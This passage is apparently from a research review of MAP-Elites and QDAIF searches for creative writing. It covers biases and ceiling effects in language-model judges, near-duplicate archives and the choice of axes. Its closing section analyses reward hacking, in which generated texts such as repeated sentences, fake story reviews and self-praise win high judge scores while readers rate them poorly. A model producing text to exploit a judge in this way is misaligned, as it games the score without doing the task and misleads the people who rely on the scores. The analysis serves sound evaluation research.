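| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |

Readers found little difference between the two groups of stories. They rated the AI stories significantly higher on elaboration and authenticity, but neither difference would remain significant after a strict correction for testing eleven qualities at once. The judge rated the AI stories significantly higher on all eleven, and gave every AI story full marks on six of them (the five in the table with an average of 5.00, plus effectiveness).

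Tutone and colleagues call this a strong self-preference bias. The term is loose, since the judge wrote none of the stories, and the strength of the bias depends on which quality is being rated. Averaged over all eleven qualities, the AI stories led by 0.40 points in the judge's scores and by 0.14 in readers' scores. On overall creativity, the leads were almost the same, at 0.10 for the judge and 0.11 for readers. The judge's lead on creativity is statistically significant because its scores hardly vary.

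The judge may also have been responding to polish. The human stories came from forum users, many of them presumably amateurs, while the AI stories came from five of the best models of the time. The two groups also answered different prompts, so the experiment can't separate a preference for AI writing from a preference for polished prose.

Of the 115 readers, 105 were native speakers of Italian, and every story was available in both English and Italian. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, so anyone who read them in Italian was reading a language model's wording. This could have hidden some of the difference between the groups.

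### Why the ratings hit the ceiling

The wording of the judge's scale probably contributed to the perfect scores. The readers' scale ran from "poor" to "excellent", while the judge's instructions defined a 5 as clear and unambiguous evidence of the quality and a 3 as mixed evidence. A competent story offers clear evidence of fluency without being exceptionally fluent, so it may correctly receive a 5. QDAIF's sentiment axis also measures confidence rather than degree.

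The sampling temperature could also have hidden differences between stories that were present in the judge's probabilities. Tutone and colleagues used a temperature of 0.2, which makes likely answers likelier by raising the odds between any two answers to the fifth power. Suppose the judge's original odds of giving a 5 rather than a 4 are four to one for one story and ninety-nine to one for another. At this temperature, the first story's odds become 1,024 to 1, so both stories will almost always get a 5. Averaging over the original probabilities would give them 4.80 and 4.99. Nobody has tried this on these stories, so it is unclear whether such differences exist and whether they would match readers' preferences.

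### The judge's idea of creativity

The judge's ratings of the human stories varied more, so they can be compared with the readers' ratings. Tutone and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two raters rank all the stories in the same order and 0 when their rankings are unrelated. Tau between the judge and the readers was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. If there were no ties, a tau of 0.23 would mean that the judge and the readers ordered about 62% of pairs of stories the same way, compared with 50% for guessing.

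Each story had only about two ratings, so the readers' averages are noisy, and even a perfect judge would have scored well below 1. Noise alone is a less convincing explanation for the weak result on surprise, though, because the same readers' ratings gave a clearly positive result for elaboration. Their ratings therefore contained some signal, but the judge's ratings for surprise reflected almost none of it.

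The judge's creativity ratings also seem to reflect different qualities from readers' ratings. Readers' ratings were most closely associated with novelty, originality, surprise, value, effectiveness and authenticity. The judge's were most closely associated with elaboration (detail and depth of development) and not at all with surprise. A search guided by such a judge could fill its archive with detailed but unsurprising stories.

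The researchers then measured each story's perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily predict the words. The judge tended to rate more predictable stories higher for novelty and originality, the opposite of what one would expect. Among the AI stories alone, the relationship was very weak and ran the other way. A MAP-Elites search mostly compares AI texts with each other, so the overall pattern is less worrying there.

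Computed measures did no better than the judge. The Creativity Index, which measures how little of a text's wording already appears on the web, had a correlation of 0.07 with readers' creativity ratings. Texts with more varied vocabulary or larger jumps in meaning between sentences tended to get similar or slightly lower ratings. So a program can't get around the judge's weaknesses just by rewarding unusual words.

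### What a ceiling does to an archive

A general preference for AI writing would not distort most decisions in a MAP-Elites search, because nearly all the candidates are AI-written and would benefit equally. The lack of variation in the scores is a bigger problem. If every story scores 5, the first to reach a cell stays there under the standard tie rule, even if later ones are better. The QD score is then five times the number of filled cells. On a 25-cell grid, it would reach its maximum of 125 once every cell was filled, and no later story could improve the archive by the judge's standard.

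The preference matters when a search starts from hand-written seed texts, as QDAIF does. The first generated text to score 5 replaces a seed that scores 4 in the same cell, even if readers would prefer the seed. With few-shot crossover, the archive also supplies the examples for later prompts, so the search would lose its human examples early and imitate its own output from then on.

How often this happens depends on the judge and the scale. Llama-3.3-70B dates from 2024, and Tutone and colleagues did not have the computing resources to test other models. GPT-4 rated the poems that Bradley and colleagues print between 7 and 9 out of 10, which leaves some room at the top but still produces many ties. Before a long run, a researcher can check for a ceiling by having the judge score a few dozen texts from the generator. If most of them get the same score, the judge won't work for step 4, however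 well it agrees with readers on average.

### Equal scores for unequal writing

Readers may see a large difference between two texts that have the same score. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this incidentally in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*. They compared an ordinary instruction-following model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with a system that switches word by word between that model and its less polished base version. For a fair comparison, they adjusted both until their automatic quality scores were nearly equal, at 5.93 for the ordinary model and 5.85 for the mixed system. Four computer science students then rated the outputs from 1 to 5.

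| Prompts | Ordinary model | Mixed system |
|---|---|---|
| NoveltyBench (short open-ended requests) | 2.83 | 4.04 |
| WildChat (real conversations with chatbots) | 3.44 | 3.83 |

A published example suggests why readers liked the ordinary model's texts less. The task was to write an email inviting a boyfriend in Munich to visit Corfu. The ordinary model ran at a temperature of 1.45, which makes unlikely words much more common, and two of its three emails broke down into gibberish. The raters gave those two 2.8 and 3.5 and the third 4.5, while the mixed system's emails got between 4.3 and 4.8. Raising the temperature makes outputs more varied but lowers their quality, and the automatic score evidently penalised the gibberish less than readers did.

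Wang and colleagues measured quality with perplexity and a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer, rather than with a prompted judge. Most of their prompts were also not literary, so the result can't show how often a judge like QDAIF's would make the same mistake. It does show that readers may not find two methods equally good when their automatic scores match, and comparisons of search methods by QD score rely on the same kind of matching.

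The four raters agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.816, which is unsurprising because some texts end in gibberish. Polished stories have much less obvious faults for readers to agree on.

### A stated author changes the verdict

Judges did not prefer AI writing in the blind comparisons in *The human-authorship halo*, which is evidence against a consistent taste for it. The researchers took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells an incident on a bus in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. In each comparison, 556 people and 13 language models chose which passage better matched a named style, such as science fiction or Cockney. Some saw no author labels, some saw the correct labels, and some saw the labels swapped.

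| Label on the passages | People choose GPT-4's version | Models choose GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Without labels, the models chose GPT-4's version about half the time. This differs from the lopsided result of Tutone and colleagues, but GPT-4 faced a harder comparison here. Its text was compared with a celebrated author's work in a published translation, and the question was about matching a style, not overall merit. A second experiment with passages by 14 models found a slight preference for AI writing (54.5%). These results suggest that a judge's preference for AI text depends heavily on what that text is compared with.

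Both people and models favoured the version labelled as human-written, and the label affected their choices more than the actual author did. Swapping the labels raised the share of choices for GPT-4's version by 13.7 percentage points among people and by 34.3 among models, and all 13 models shifted in the same direction.

The models' inconsistency is easy to check in one of the styles, the lipogram, which avoids a chosen letter. The letter here was "e", and GPT-4's attempt contained nine of them. The models chose this attempt in 29% of comparisons when its label was correct and in 64% when the label named a human author. One model praised it for leaving out the letter throughout. People became less likely to choose it when it carried the human label, though each of these figures is based on fewer than 40 choices.

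The models' explanations also changed with the labels. In the second experiment, the researchers compared 5,846 pairs of explanations in which a model had judged the same two passages, once with correct labels and once with swapped labels. The model changed its choice in 32.5% of the pairs. When both explanations mentioned how well the passages followed a formal rule, they favored different passages on that point 30% of the time. When both mentioned clarity, they did so only 9% of the time. Some of these changes are probably random, because the models in the first experiment sometimes changed their choices even when the labels stayed the same.

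QDAIF doesn't give the judge an author's name, so this bias doesn't affect an ordinary search. It could make the seed texts harder to replace if the prompt labelled them as human-written and the others as generated. Given these findings, human readers who check the texts also shouldn't know which ones come from a model. The findings also suggest that naming a criterion in a rubric doesn't guarantee that the judge will apply it consistently, although judges seem to apply clarity more consistently than style or rule-following.

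### Whose judgement counts

None of these studies relied only on people with literary training. Wang and colleagues used computer science students, QDAIF's readers were co-authors and colleagues, and Tutone and colleagues recruited a mix of academics, students and the general public. Expert readers might have agreed with the language-model judges more than these readers did, or less.

Readers trained in creative writing judge literary quality differently from general readers. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, had both groups compare short passages in the style of well-known authors without knowing who had written them. Trained readers strongly preferred the passages by human writers to those by prompted models, but general readers did not share this preference. Trained readers also agreed with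 one another more about which passage was better written, with a kappa of 0.41 against 0.08 for general readers.

These kappas imply a limit on how often any judge can match an individual reader. If readers choose each side equally often overall, two trained readers agree on about 70% of pairs and two general readers on 54%. When a share *p* of readers prefers one passage, two of them agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². For general readers, this equals 0.54 when *p* is about 0.64. A judge that always chose the more popular passage would match an individual general reader at most about 64% of the time, and a trained reader at most about 82%.

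Judges may fail because they have not learned what experts know. Trained readers notice clichés and empty description that others accept, and their agreement suggests that they share at least part of a standard. If so, the remedy is to train or test judges on the opinions of experienced writers. Ratings from general readers would be of little use as a target, since those readers barely agree with each other.

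The opposing view is that people share no single standard of quality for the judge to match. At a kappa of 0.41, trained readers still disagree on nearly a third of pairs. Their preference for human writing also reversed when the researchers trained a model further on an author's complete works. And if general readers enjoy a story that experts dislike, the experts aren't obviously right about its quality, especially when the archive is for general readers.

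*CreativeInstruct* is weak evidence for the second view, that people have no shared idea of quality. Its three annotators agreed on quality less often than chance would predict, but all three rated only 14 of the same prompts. With so few prompts, the margin of error for a single pair of annotators would be about 0.5 in either direction, so the study was too small to rule out a modest level of real agreement.

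The automatic measures in the same paper show competing standards more clearly. The researchers compared stories from ordinary models with stories from versions they had trained to be more creative. GPT-5-mini, a judge from 2025, rated the stories for coherence, fluency and relevance, and a reward model based on human preferences rated the writing. In four of the five comparisons, GPT-5-mini rated the ordinary model higher for both coherence and relevance, but the reward model scored the more creative version's writing higher. A search would therefore collect different stories depending on which of the two supplied *f*.

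No judge can satisfy every reader, as the second view holds, but this doesn't explain all of the judges' failures. A judge that gives every story a 5 doesn't match the preferences of experts, general readers or anyone else. Readers who disagree with each other may still have stable tastes, one for plain prose and another for ornate, and a judge could learn to predict either. Someone who builds an archive therefore has to decide whom it is for and test the judge against those readers' choices, preferably between texts that the judge scored highly.

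MAP-Elites can also avoid some of these disputes. If readers disagree because some like plain prose and others ornate, style can be an axis instead of part of the quality score. The archive would then keep the best text of each kind, and readers could choose for themselves. The judge would still have to compare ornate stories with each other, but no longer with plain ones.

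## Whether a full archive is a varied collection

An archive can have a high-scoring text in every cell and still contain almost the same story several times. MAP-Elites only compares texts within a cell, so it can keep two near-copies if the judge puts them in different cells. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* gives an example from a run that sorted stories about a spy and a politician into 20 equally sized cells from horror to romance. In four of the five elites the paper shows from late in the run, a spy steals jewels from a rich politician's home and comes back some days later for the money in the safe.

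| Cell | Judge's probability of "romance" | What sets this version apart | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–0.05 | Louis has lead doors and has intruders shot | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.25–0.30 | Mr Smith has barbed wire around his mansions | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.50–0.55 | Mr Jones has no special defences | 0.99 |
| 15 | 0.75–0.80 | Mr Jones becomes suspicious and follows the spy | 0.99 |

Nobody falls in love in any version, yet the probability the judge assigns to "romance" rises from at most 5% to at least 75%. Together, the four stories add 3.94 points to the QD score, while a single copy would add 0.99.

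"Varied" can mean that the judge spreads the texts along the axis, that readers notice the same spread, or that the texts also differ in plot, style and everything else the axis leaves out. Coverage measures only the judge's spread. The robbery stories have high coverage, but their plots vary little. No reader in the study labelled them, but readers seem unlikely to call the fourth version a romance.

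### Readers can see a spread in near-identical stories

A better judge might have put all four robberies in the same cell, and the search would then have kept only one. A better judge wouldn't help when the labels are right but the stories are still nearly the same, as happened with the stories that Bradley and colleagues sorted by ending.

Of the 16 story sets from the main methods, the one with the highest human QD score, 0.933, contains five stories. In three of them, a rich politician hires a spy to steal something, the spy does the job well, and the politician's own son recognises the spy and calls the police. The spy is then executed in one story, charged with treason in another, and escapes in the third. Readers gave all three stories full marks. They also saw a range of endings across the set, although they disagreed about some of the stories in between.

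The human QD score couldn't have revealed the repetition, because the readers rated and labelled each story separately. The researchers note that the stories share a premise. The set might suit someone who wants several endings for one plot, but someone who wants five ideas for a story would get about three.

A small change can also alter a story's genre. In the set sorted by genre, one spy plans to kill a politician in a motel room, extract his organs and cook his favourite dish. Another plans to kill a politician while posing as his servant and cooking his favourite dish. Both readers called the first story horror and the second neutral, as the judge did. So when two near-copies are in different cells, the judge may have labelled both correctly.

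### How one story comes to fill several cells

The search easily produces near-copies, because in few-shot crossover a child often resembles its parents. If a parent has a quality score of 0.98, a copy with one altered detail will probably score about as well. The copy enters the archive if that detail changes the judge's answer about diversity enough to place it in a cell that is empty or has a weaker elite. A different story with the same quality score would be harder to write and would have no advantage in the search.

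The same thing happened with opinions about vegetables. On the even grid for sentiment, the elite in cell 5 recommends vegetables for vitamin A but calls their taste awful. The elite in cell 15 recommends them for vitamin K but calls them bland. The elite in cell 19, at the most positive end, recommends them for both vitamins but calls them a little boring. All three repeat themselves in the same pattern and score 0.99.

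Counting each plot only once can change which archive looks better. For genre, the even grid had a higher QD score than the uneven one, and its five printed elites also add up to more, 4.92 against 4.76. But those five stories have only two plots, the robbery and a politician who catches his wife spying. The uneven grid's five stories have three: a plan to cook a politician's organs, a spy and a politician who investigate each other, and a secret love. If we count only the best version of each plot, the totals become 1.97 for the even grid and 2.96 for the uneven one. These are only five of 20 cells from one run of each grid, so the other cells could reverse the order again.

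### What happened with other axes

Bradley and colleagues tried each of the five other story axes once. In these runs, the QD score is a poor indicator of how clearly the printed stories differ along the axis.

| Axis | QD score (out of 20) | Empty cells | What the printed elites are like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero spy to hero politician | 19.6 | none | different heroes, but the politician's story has no spy |
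| Historical to science fiction | 18.9 | one, at the science-fiction end | obvious science fiction, but no recognisable historical period |
| Adult to child readers | 17.7 | two, at the adult end | a conspiracy thriller and a forest adventure |
| Third to first person | 16.6 | some, towards the ends | "he" in one story and "I" in the other |
| Poetic to formal | 12.7 | many, at the poetic end | repetitive verse and plain prose |

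The archive for heroes was full, but some of its stories lacked either the spy or the politician. Every story was supposed to contain both. In the most extreme hero-politician story, an ambitious politician tries to win the trust of a wealthy rival, and no spy appears. The quality prompt specifies both characters, but the judge still gave this story 0.81, and no higher-scoring story reached its cell. The axis rewarded stories for concentrating on one character, although the researchers observe that a writer working on a story about a spy and a politician would naturally care how the two interact.

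The "historical" story has a different problem, which is that it mentions no date, period or historical event. It takes place in "a land of political intrigue", with a charming politician and a spy who moves like a shadow. Several of its sentences come word for word from an example story in the paper's appendix. The story at the other end of the axis has a futuristic city, neural networks and a cybernetic implant. The first story was probably labelled "historical" because there were only two labels to choose from. "Historical" fits a story without advanced technology better than "science fiction" does, even if the story could be set in the present. If so, the axis runs from science fiction to everything else, and readers would recognise only the science fiction end.

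The poetic end had the opposite problem, with many empty cells around its weakest printed elite, a chant about "a walk of memories, a walk of grace". Anyone browsing the archive can tell from these gaps that the search found almost nothing good in verse, but they get no similar warning about the historical end.

All five runs used a judge from 2023. A newer judge might reject a story without a spy, or apply a stricter standard before labelling a story historical. But even if the judge labelled the hero correctly, the problem with the hero axis would remain if nobody had asked the judge about the relationship between the characters.

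### Variety in what the axes leave out

The best evidence that QDAIF can add variety beyond its axes comes from the test in which GPT-4 wrote 100 sorting programs with QDAIF and 100 with plain requests. The grid's axes were a program's readability and whether it saved time, memory or a bit of both, not the type of algorithm.

| Algorithm | QDAIF | Plain requests |
|---|---|---|
| Bubble sort | 47 | 95 |
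| Insertion sort | 20 | 5 (with selection sort) |
| Quick sort | 19 | 0 |
| Selection sort | 12 | counted above |
| Merge sort | 2 | 0 |

Two programs picked at random use different algorithms about 70% of the time for QDAIF and 10% for plain requests. This extra variety came with almost no loss of correctness, since 77 of QDAIF's programs passed the tests, compared with 78 of the others. QDAIF's only seed was a bubble sort, so its search had moved on to other algorithms.

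These figures describe all 100 programs, but each archive kept only six. The paper prints two elites from each method: a quick sort and an insertion sort from QDAIF, and two bubble sorts from the plain requests. These examples fit the overall pattern but can't establish how varied the full archives were.

QDAIF's instruction to use a different approach may also explain much of the variety. The researchers tested that instruction without an archive for poems, but not here. The robbery stories came from few-shot crossover, which encourages imitation and includes no instruction to change the plot.

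Rewriting doesn't guarantee variety either. In one chain of poems by GPT-3.5-Turbo, each poem after a mysterious sonnet opens with "In fields of emerald, a gentle sway", although the requested form and tone keep changing. The prompt specified the new form and tone, but not new images or a new opening. GPT-4's rewrites were more varied, so variety also depends on the generator.

Coverage and other kinds of variety can move in opposite directions. *MAP-Elites with Transverse Assessment for Multimodal Problems in Creative Domains* (Zammit, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2024) evolved descriptions and cover images for seven invented video games. The grid's axes were the topic of the description and the complexity and colourfulness of the image. The paper compared standard MAP-Elites with a version that can pair a new text with another elite's image, or a new image with another elite's text.

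The new version had significantly lower coverage for two of the seven games and higher coverage for none. But its descriptions were further apart in meaning, as measured by embeddings. The average distance was greater for three games, and the distance to the most similar description was greater for four. For *The Princess of Thieves*, coverage fell while the distance to the most similar description rose. Part of that rise could come from having fewer texts, since a smaller collection tends to have larger gaps. Average distance doesn't have this bias, so the result for the other three games is more convincing. Zammit and colleagues used GPT-2 for the texts and did not have people read them, so it is unclear whether anyone would notice the difference.

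### Current models still tell similar stories

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) gives some idea of how much sameness a generator can bring to an archive. It compared stories by ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, with human stories from a Reddit forum that answered the same 44 prompts. An annotator read one story and then chose which of two others had the more similar narrative.

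People found this fairly easy. Two annotators agreed on 86 of 100 comparisons, a kappa of about 0.72 if guessing gives 50% agreement. When the first story was by one model and the options were a human story and a story by another model, they picked the other model's story 91% of the time. GPT-5 matched the human choices 81% of the time, so a model can make these comparisons reasonably well.

For the full set of stories, D K and Hatzel used embeddings of each story's themes, actions and outcomes. They tested which of two stories was closer to a first one, when only one of the two came from the same source. If the first story was human, the other human story was closer only 31% of the time. For most of the models, the second story by the same model was closer 80% to 90% of the time. The researchers conclude that models from the leading companies write something close to an average human story,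 which resembles many individual stories but lacks the differences between them.

D K and Hatzel also showed each model the earlier model-written stories for a prompt, including those by other models, and asked it to write one as different as possible. This made each model's stories less similar to each other, but they still resembled other models' stories much more than human ones. The result seems to conflict with the sorting experiment, where an instruction to take a different approach may have helped a great deal. One possible reason for the difference is that a model can choose from a short list of well-known sorting algorithms, while a story can differ in almost any way. The comparisons also differed, since D K and Hatzel compared models with people and the sorting experiment compared two ways of prompting one model.

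None of this evidence comes from an archive, and a grid could force more variety than a prompt does. But the stories may share habits that the grid doesn't measure. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites work by Russell and colleagues, who found that AI stories over-explain their themes and tend to have tidy, single-thread plots. A search could fill every cell from horror to romance with such stories, and its QD score would not reflect their similarity.

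### Adding an axis during the search

Bradley and colleagues list the need to specify axes in advance as a limitation of QDAIF, because a search for different genres won't explore different narrators unless someone asks for them. Adding an axis for each missing kind of variety would address this, but each one multiplies the number of cells. Genre, ending and the five other axes they tried would make ten million cells if each axis were divided into ten. If each were divided into two, they would make 128, which a search of 2,000 rounds could plausibly fill.

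Another option is to start with one axis and add more later. When the axes were genre and ending, a search that gained its second axis halfway through came close to the QD score of one that had both from the start, and its best story more often had the higher quality score. A smaller grid probably helps early on because the search spends more time improving stories and less time filling empty cells.

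Replacing the first axis, instead of adding another to it, helped only when the search switched from ending to genre. That change raised the QD score significantly, bringing it close to that of the full search. Switching from genre to ending brought no noticeable improvement over searching by genre alone.

The paper presents these experiments as a step towards choosing axes automatically, with a model such as GPT-4 suggesting new ones while the search runs. In the tests, though, the researchers chose both axes themselves and scored every run on a grid made from them, so the second axis was bound to count as useful. The results suggest that a search can adapt to a new axis halfway through, but they don't show whether a model can suggest a useful one.

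### Letting a model propose the axes

Language models can suggest plausible dimensions. *Luminate* (Suh, Chen and colleagues, 2023), posted in the same month as the QDAIF paper, describes a writing tool in which the user enters a request and a language model proposes dimensions such as genre, setting or plot complexity, with possible values for each. The model then writes texts for different combinations of values, and the user can arrange them along one or two of the dimensions. The tool has no elites and doesn't search for better texts, but its dimensions could serve as axes for a MAP-Elites search.

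The main argument for this approach is that people find it hard to list the dimensions of their own work. Suh and colleagues cite research in which even experts struggled. In their example, someone asks for a story about a rabbit and gets one about a curious, adventurous rabbit named Flora. The writer may only then realise that the rabbit's personality was a choice, and may revise Flora instead of considering other rabbits. A list of dimensions shows the writer such choices before they settle on an answer.

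A plausible axis may still be bad for a search. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) uses a language model to set up searches for robot skills, including their axes. The researchers found it easy to get an axis that seems relevant, but consider it difficult to find one that both drives exploration and produces differences useful for the task, so they restrict the possible axes and try them one after another. A simulator can check whether a robot succeeds, which helps to tell a useful axis from a merely plausible one, but for stories someone would have to read the results.

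The hero axis, for example, sounds relevant to a story about a spy and a politician, and the search filled it almost perfectly, but it drew attention away from what happens between the two characters. A model that proposed axes and judged them by QD score would have ranked it first of the five axes.

### Names that readers understand

Axes don't need names. Guo and colleagues combine explicit features, such as readability, with a two-dimensional map that places texts by their embeddings. They build the map once, from 1,000 reference texts per task, and keep it fixed so that a text's position doesn't change between runs. The four robberies would probably land close together on such a map because their wording is so similar, and would have to compete for one or a few cells.

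This avoids the main objection to named axes, which is that they build the judge's categories into the result. The archive's historical stories are whatever the judge calls historical, and a user may mistake them for the real range of historical stories. A search built on familiar labels such as horror and romance also doesn't reward finding a story that would need a new label.

But a map of embeddings has categories of its own, which are harder to inspect. Its distances depend on the embedding model and the reference texts, and two stories with the same plot can be far apart if one is set on a farm and the other in a submarine. A writer also can't ask for the cell of stories with happy endings, because no cell is defined that way.

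Mistakes are easier to find when the axes have names, because anyone can object that the fourth robbery story isn't a romance, but nobody can tell whether a story is in the wrong place on an unnamed map. This is a good reason to prefer named axes for a collection that people will browse, provided that the intended readers help choose them. A model can suggest axes, and reading a few stories from each end would quickly expose one like "historical", where one end has no clear character. Embeddings can still help detect what the names leave out, such as four cells containing the same robbery.

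## How archives fill with texts that exploit the judge

Near-copies can make an archive look better than it is. So can *judge exploitation*, also called reward hacking, in which the judge's score rises because of the judge's errors and not because the writing improves. This can happen without anyone planning it. In the story and opinion searches of *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, the generator never saw the judge's prompt or scores, yet some of its texts look as if someone had written them to please the judge.

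The argument that a MAP-Elites search will tend to collect such texts has four premises:

1. The archive keeps the text with the highest score in each cell.
2. The judge's scores contain errors, and some errors are tied to features of the text, such as its length or a stock phrase.
3. The generator can produce texts with those features.
4. Elites serve as examples for new texts, so their features turn up again in their children.

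If all four conditions hold, texts with an overrated feature win cells more often than their quality warrants, and the feature becomes more common among the next candidates.

### Do the premises hold?

The archive keeps top scores by design, including lucky ones.

Errors are easier to spot with the story prompt because it lists repeated sentences and titles as faults. A search that started without hand-written examples kept a text that was one sentence printed twice: "The son of a rich politician is being blackmailed by a foreign spy." The judge scored it 0.998 out of 1, and readers gave it 2 out of 5. Another text from the same run contains only the title of a John le Carré novel, the author's name and a few words in brackets. It scored 0.996, and both readers gave it the lowest rating. In a third text, the generator assigned the two required roles to characters from different novels and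 then repeated the assignment ("Leamas is the suspicious spy in the story"). It scored 0.997, although nothing happens in it.

These are errors by the standard of the judge's own prompt. The judge's answers about the repetitive vegetable opinions were correct, but their prompt covered only whether a text was on topic. Both problems make the archive worse for readers, but they need different fixes. A new prompt might fix the opinions, while the stories need a judge that applies the prompt it already has.

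That judge dates from 2023, and a current one would probably detect a repeated sentence. But the argument holds as long as judges make some errors, and later judges still make many. In the test by Tutone and colleagues, for example, Llama-3.3-70B gave AI stories full marks on six qualities that readers rated as middling.

The generator could easily produce the kind of text that the judge overrated. Its prompt began with a heading about "a suspicious spy and a rich politician", and the criteria in the judge's prompt included the same two characters, described in almost the same words. Text that repeated the heading therefore also repeated the judge's criteria.

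In one run that started from seed texts and sorted stories by genre, later stories inherited details from earlier ones. In round 59, the generator wrote about a faceless doll with red eyes that turns out to be a spy. In round 502, a doll with "scary red eyes" kidnaps a politician's baby, and in round 503 the spy itself is "full of scary red eyes". The judge placed all three stories close to the horror end. The later two scored only 0.622 and 0.731, so a feature can last for hundreds of rounds without a high score. Few better stories were probably competing for those cells.

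### How much of a winning score is error

Suppose that a text's score is its true quality plus an error:

*S* = *Q* + *E*

Suppose also that *Q* and *E* are independent and follow bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score is on average 2.51 × √2 = 3.55 above the mean. Quality and error vary equally, so each accounts on average for half of this difference, which makes the winner about 1.77 better than the average text.

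| Candidates | Lead of the top score | Part due to quality | Part due to error | Quality of the truly best text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The share due to error is 1 − *r*², where *r* is the correlation between scores and quality. Here *r* is 0.71, so the share is one half. It would be 19% for a judge with a correlation of 0.9 and 75% for one with a correlation of 0.5.

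By itself, this kind of error is fairly harmless. The winner's true quality still rises with the number of candidates, so a longer search still finds better texts, though their scores are too high. If the error is random, scoring the winner again also reveals it, because the second score has a new error that averages zero, and the lead drops from 3.55 to about 1.77. Children don't inherit random error either, because each child's score has its own.

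By contrast, an error tied to a feature of the text recurs each time the text is scored. Suppose the judge's only mistake is to add 3 to the score of any text containing a certain phrase, and that 2 of the 100 candidates contain it. The best of the other 98 has a score and a quality of about 2.5. The better of the two with the phrase has an average quality of only 0.56 but an average score of 3.56, so it usually wins.

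The effect on later generations depends on how many candidates inherit the phrase. If half of the next 100 contain it, the best of those 50 has a quality of about 2.25 and a score of 5.25. Once the phrase is common, most contests are between texts that contain it, so quality decides them again. The lasting damage is the phrase itself. The archive recovers if readers don't mind it, but if the exploit is a habit of saying everything three times, every later elite will have that habit.

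Rescoring wouldn't help with QDAIF's opinions and stories, because the same text in the same prompt gives essentially the same probabilities each time. It could remove some of the error from GPT-4's ratings of poems, which varied slightly. In both cases, rescoring can't reveal a preference that stays the same each time.

### Equal scores, very different ratings

The clearest sign that texts exploit a prompted judge comes from searches without seed texts, where the generator wrote the first texts from the heading alone and the archive grew from those. Bradley and colleagues found that the judge's QD scores were comparable with and without seeds, but the human QD score averaged 0.383 without seeds and 0.772 with them.

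Each row below covers five published texts from a search with seeds and five from a search without them. Besides the standard search, the researchers tried a version that replaces only one of the three examples in the generator's prompt at a time.

| Search | Judge's average, with seeds | Judge's average, without | Readers' average, with seeds | Readers' average, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, opinions | 0.997 | 0.997 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
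| Standard, genre | 0.956 | 0.970 | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| Standard, ending | 0.992 | 0.986 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| One replaced, opinions | 0.990 | 0.986 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| One replaced, genre | 0.843 | 0.963 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| One replaced, ending | 0.987 | 0.989 | 4.2 | 2.6 |

Readers gave the texts from seeded searches an average rating of 3.85, against 2.52 for the others. The judge's average score was slightly higher for the others, at 0.982 against 0.961. This difference comes from one seeded story that scored 0.321. It contains neither a spy nor a politician, and readers also gave it the lowest rating. Without it, both groups average 0.98.

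The standard search by genre has the widest gap between the judge's scores and the readers' ratings. Four of its five texts without seeds are reviews of stories that don't exist. One includes the sentence "The story is well written and has a lot of suspense." The judge gave these four reviews an average score of 0.992, while both readers gave each of them a 1. The judge gave the four seeded stories from the same cells an average of 0.991, and the readers gave them an average of 4.1.

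The exception in the table is the opinion search that replaced one example at a time. Readers liked its texts better without seeds, so starting without seeds doesn't always lead to bad texts. Each row compares one run per condition, so the size of any single gap is uncertain. But in the other five comparisons, readers preferred the texts from seeded searches by more than a full point on a scale that spans four points.

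The run by genre suggests that the search pushed texts towards the judge's blind spots. The other possibility is that a 13-billion-parameter generator without examples simply writes reviews and titles, and the judge fails to penalise them. Of the three texts printed from the run's first rounds, with scores of 0.378, 0.679 and 0.977, only the one with the highest score opened with a book title. All three texts printed from rounds 501 to 503 did, and they scored between 0.986 and 0.996. Six texts can't establish that the titles caused the rise, and nobody has published a test that deletes the title and scores the text again.

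### Repetition, praise and length

The same doubt applies to repetition. Late in the run that sorted opinions on an even grid, each of the five printed elites makes a single statement three times with small changes, and each scores 0.99. Small language models are prone to such loops even without selection for them.

The unguided baselines provide a rough check because they used the same generator. The paper prints twelve opinions from rounds 501 to 503 of four QDAIF searches, and six of them repeat a whole sentence exactly or almost exactly. In one, the claim that vegetables are better for you than meat appears eight times. None of the nine opinions printed from about the same stage of the fixed prompt, the shuffled prompt and random search loops. Random search is the most informative of the three because it also feeds the generator its own earlier texts, which evidently wasn't enough to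 make it loop in these examples. Quality-only search, which the judge does steer, ended up with texts that kept returning to "I don't like".

This suggests that selection is responsible, not just a weakness of the generator, though the numbers are small and the texts within a run are related. Repetition may have raised scores because the judge was asked about the topic and each repetition is another statement on it.

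Self-praise is less clearly a fault than the four reviews suggest. In one seeded search, the story in the most romantic cell opens "Suspenseful and exciting, this story was about a spy", and the judge scored it 0.99. The story goes on to a secret love and a discovered letter, and readers gave it an average of 4.5. The opening may have raised the judge's score, but it did readers little harm, unlike self-praise that replaces the story.

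GPT-4 may rate poems higher simply because they are longer. It gave a mysterious hymn of eight lines 8 out of 10 and one of twenty lines 9, and its other high-rated poems also tended to be longer. The longer hymn may well be better, and Bradley and colleagues point to its more worshipful language. But GPT-4 also gave a 9 to a 25-line limerick, and limericks normally have five lines. The examples are hand-picked, so they can't show how strong the tendency is. In these experiments, a cap of 512 tokens on GPT-4's output would have stopped the poems from growing indefinitely.

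The researchers themselves write only that they suspect reward hacking in the searches with a prompted judge.

### When the score is a similarity

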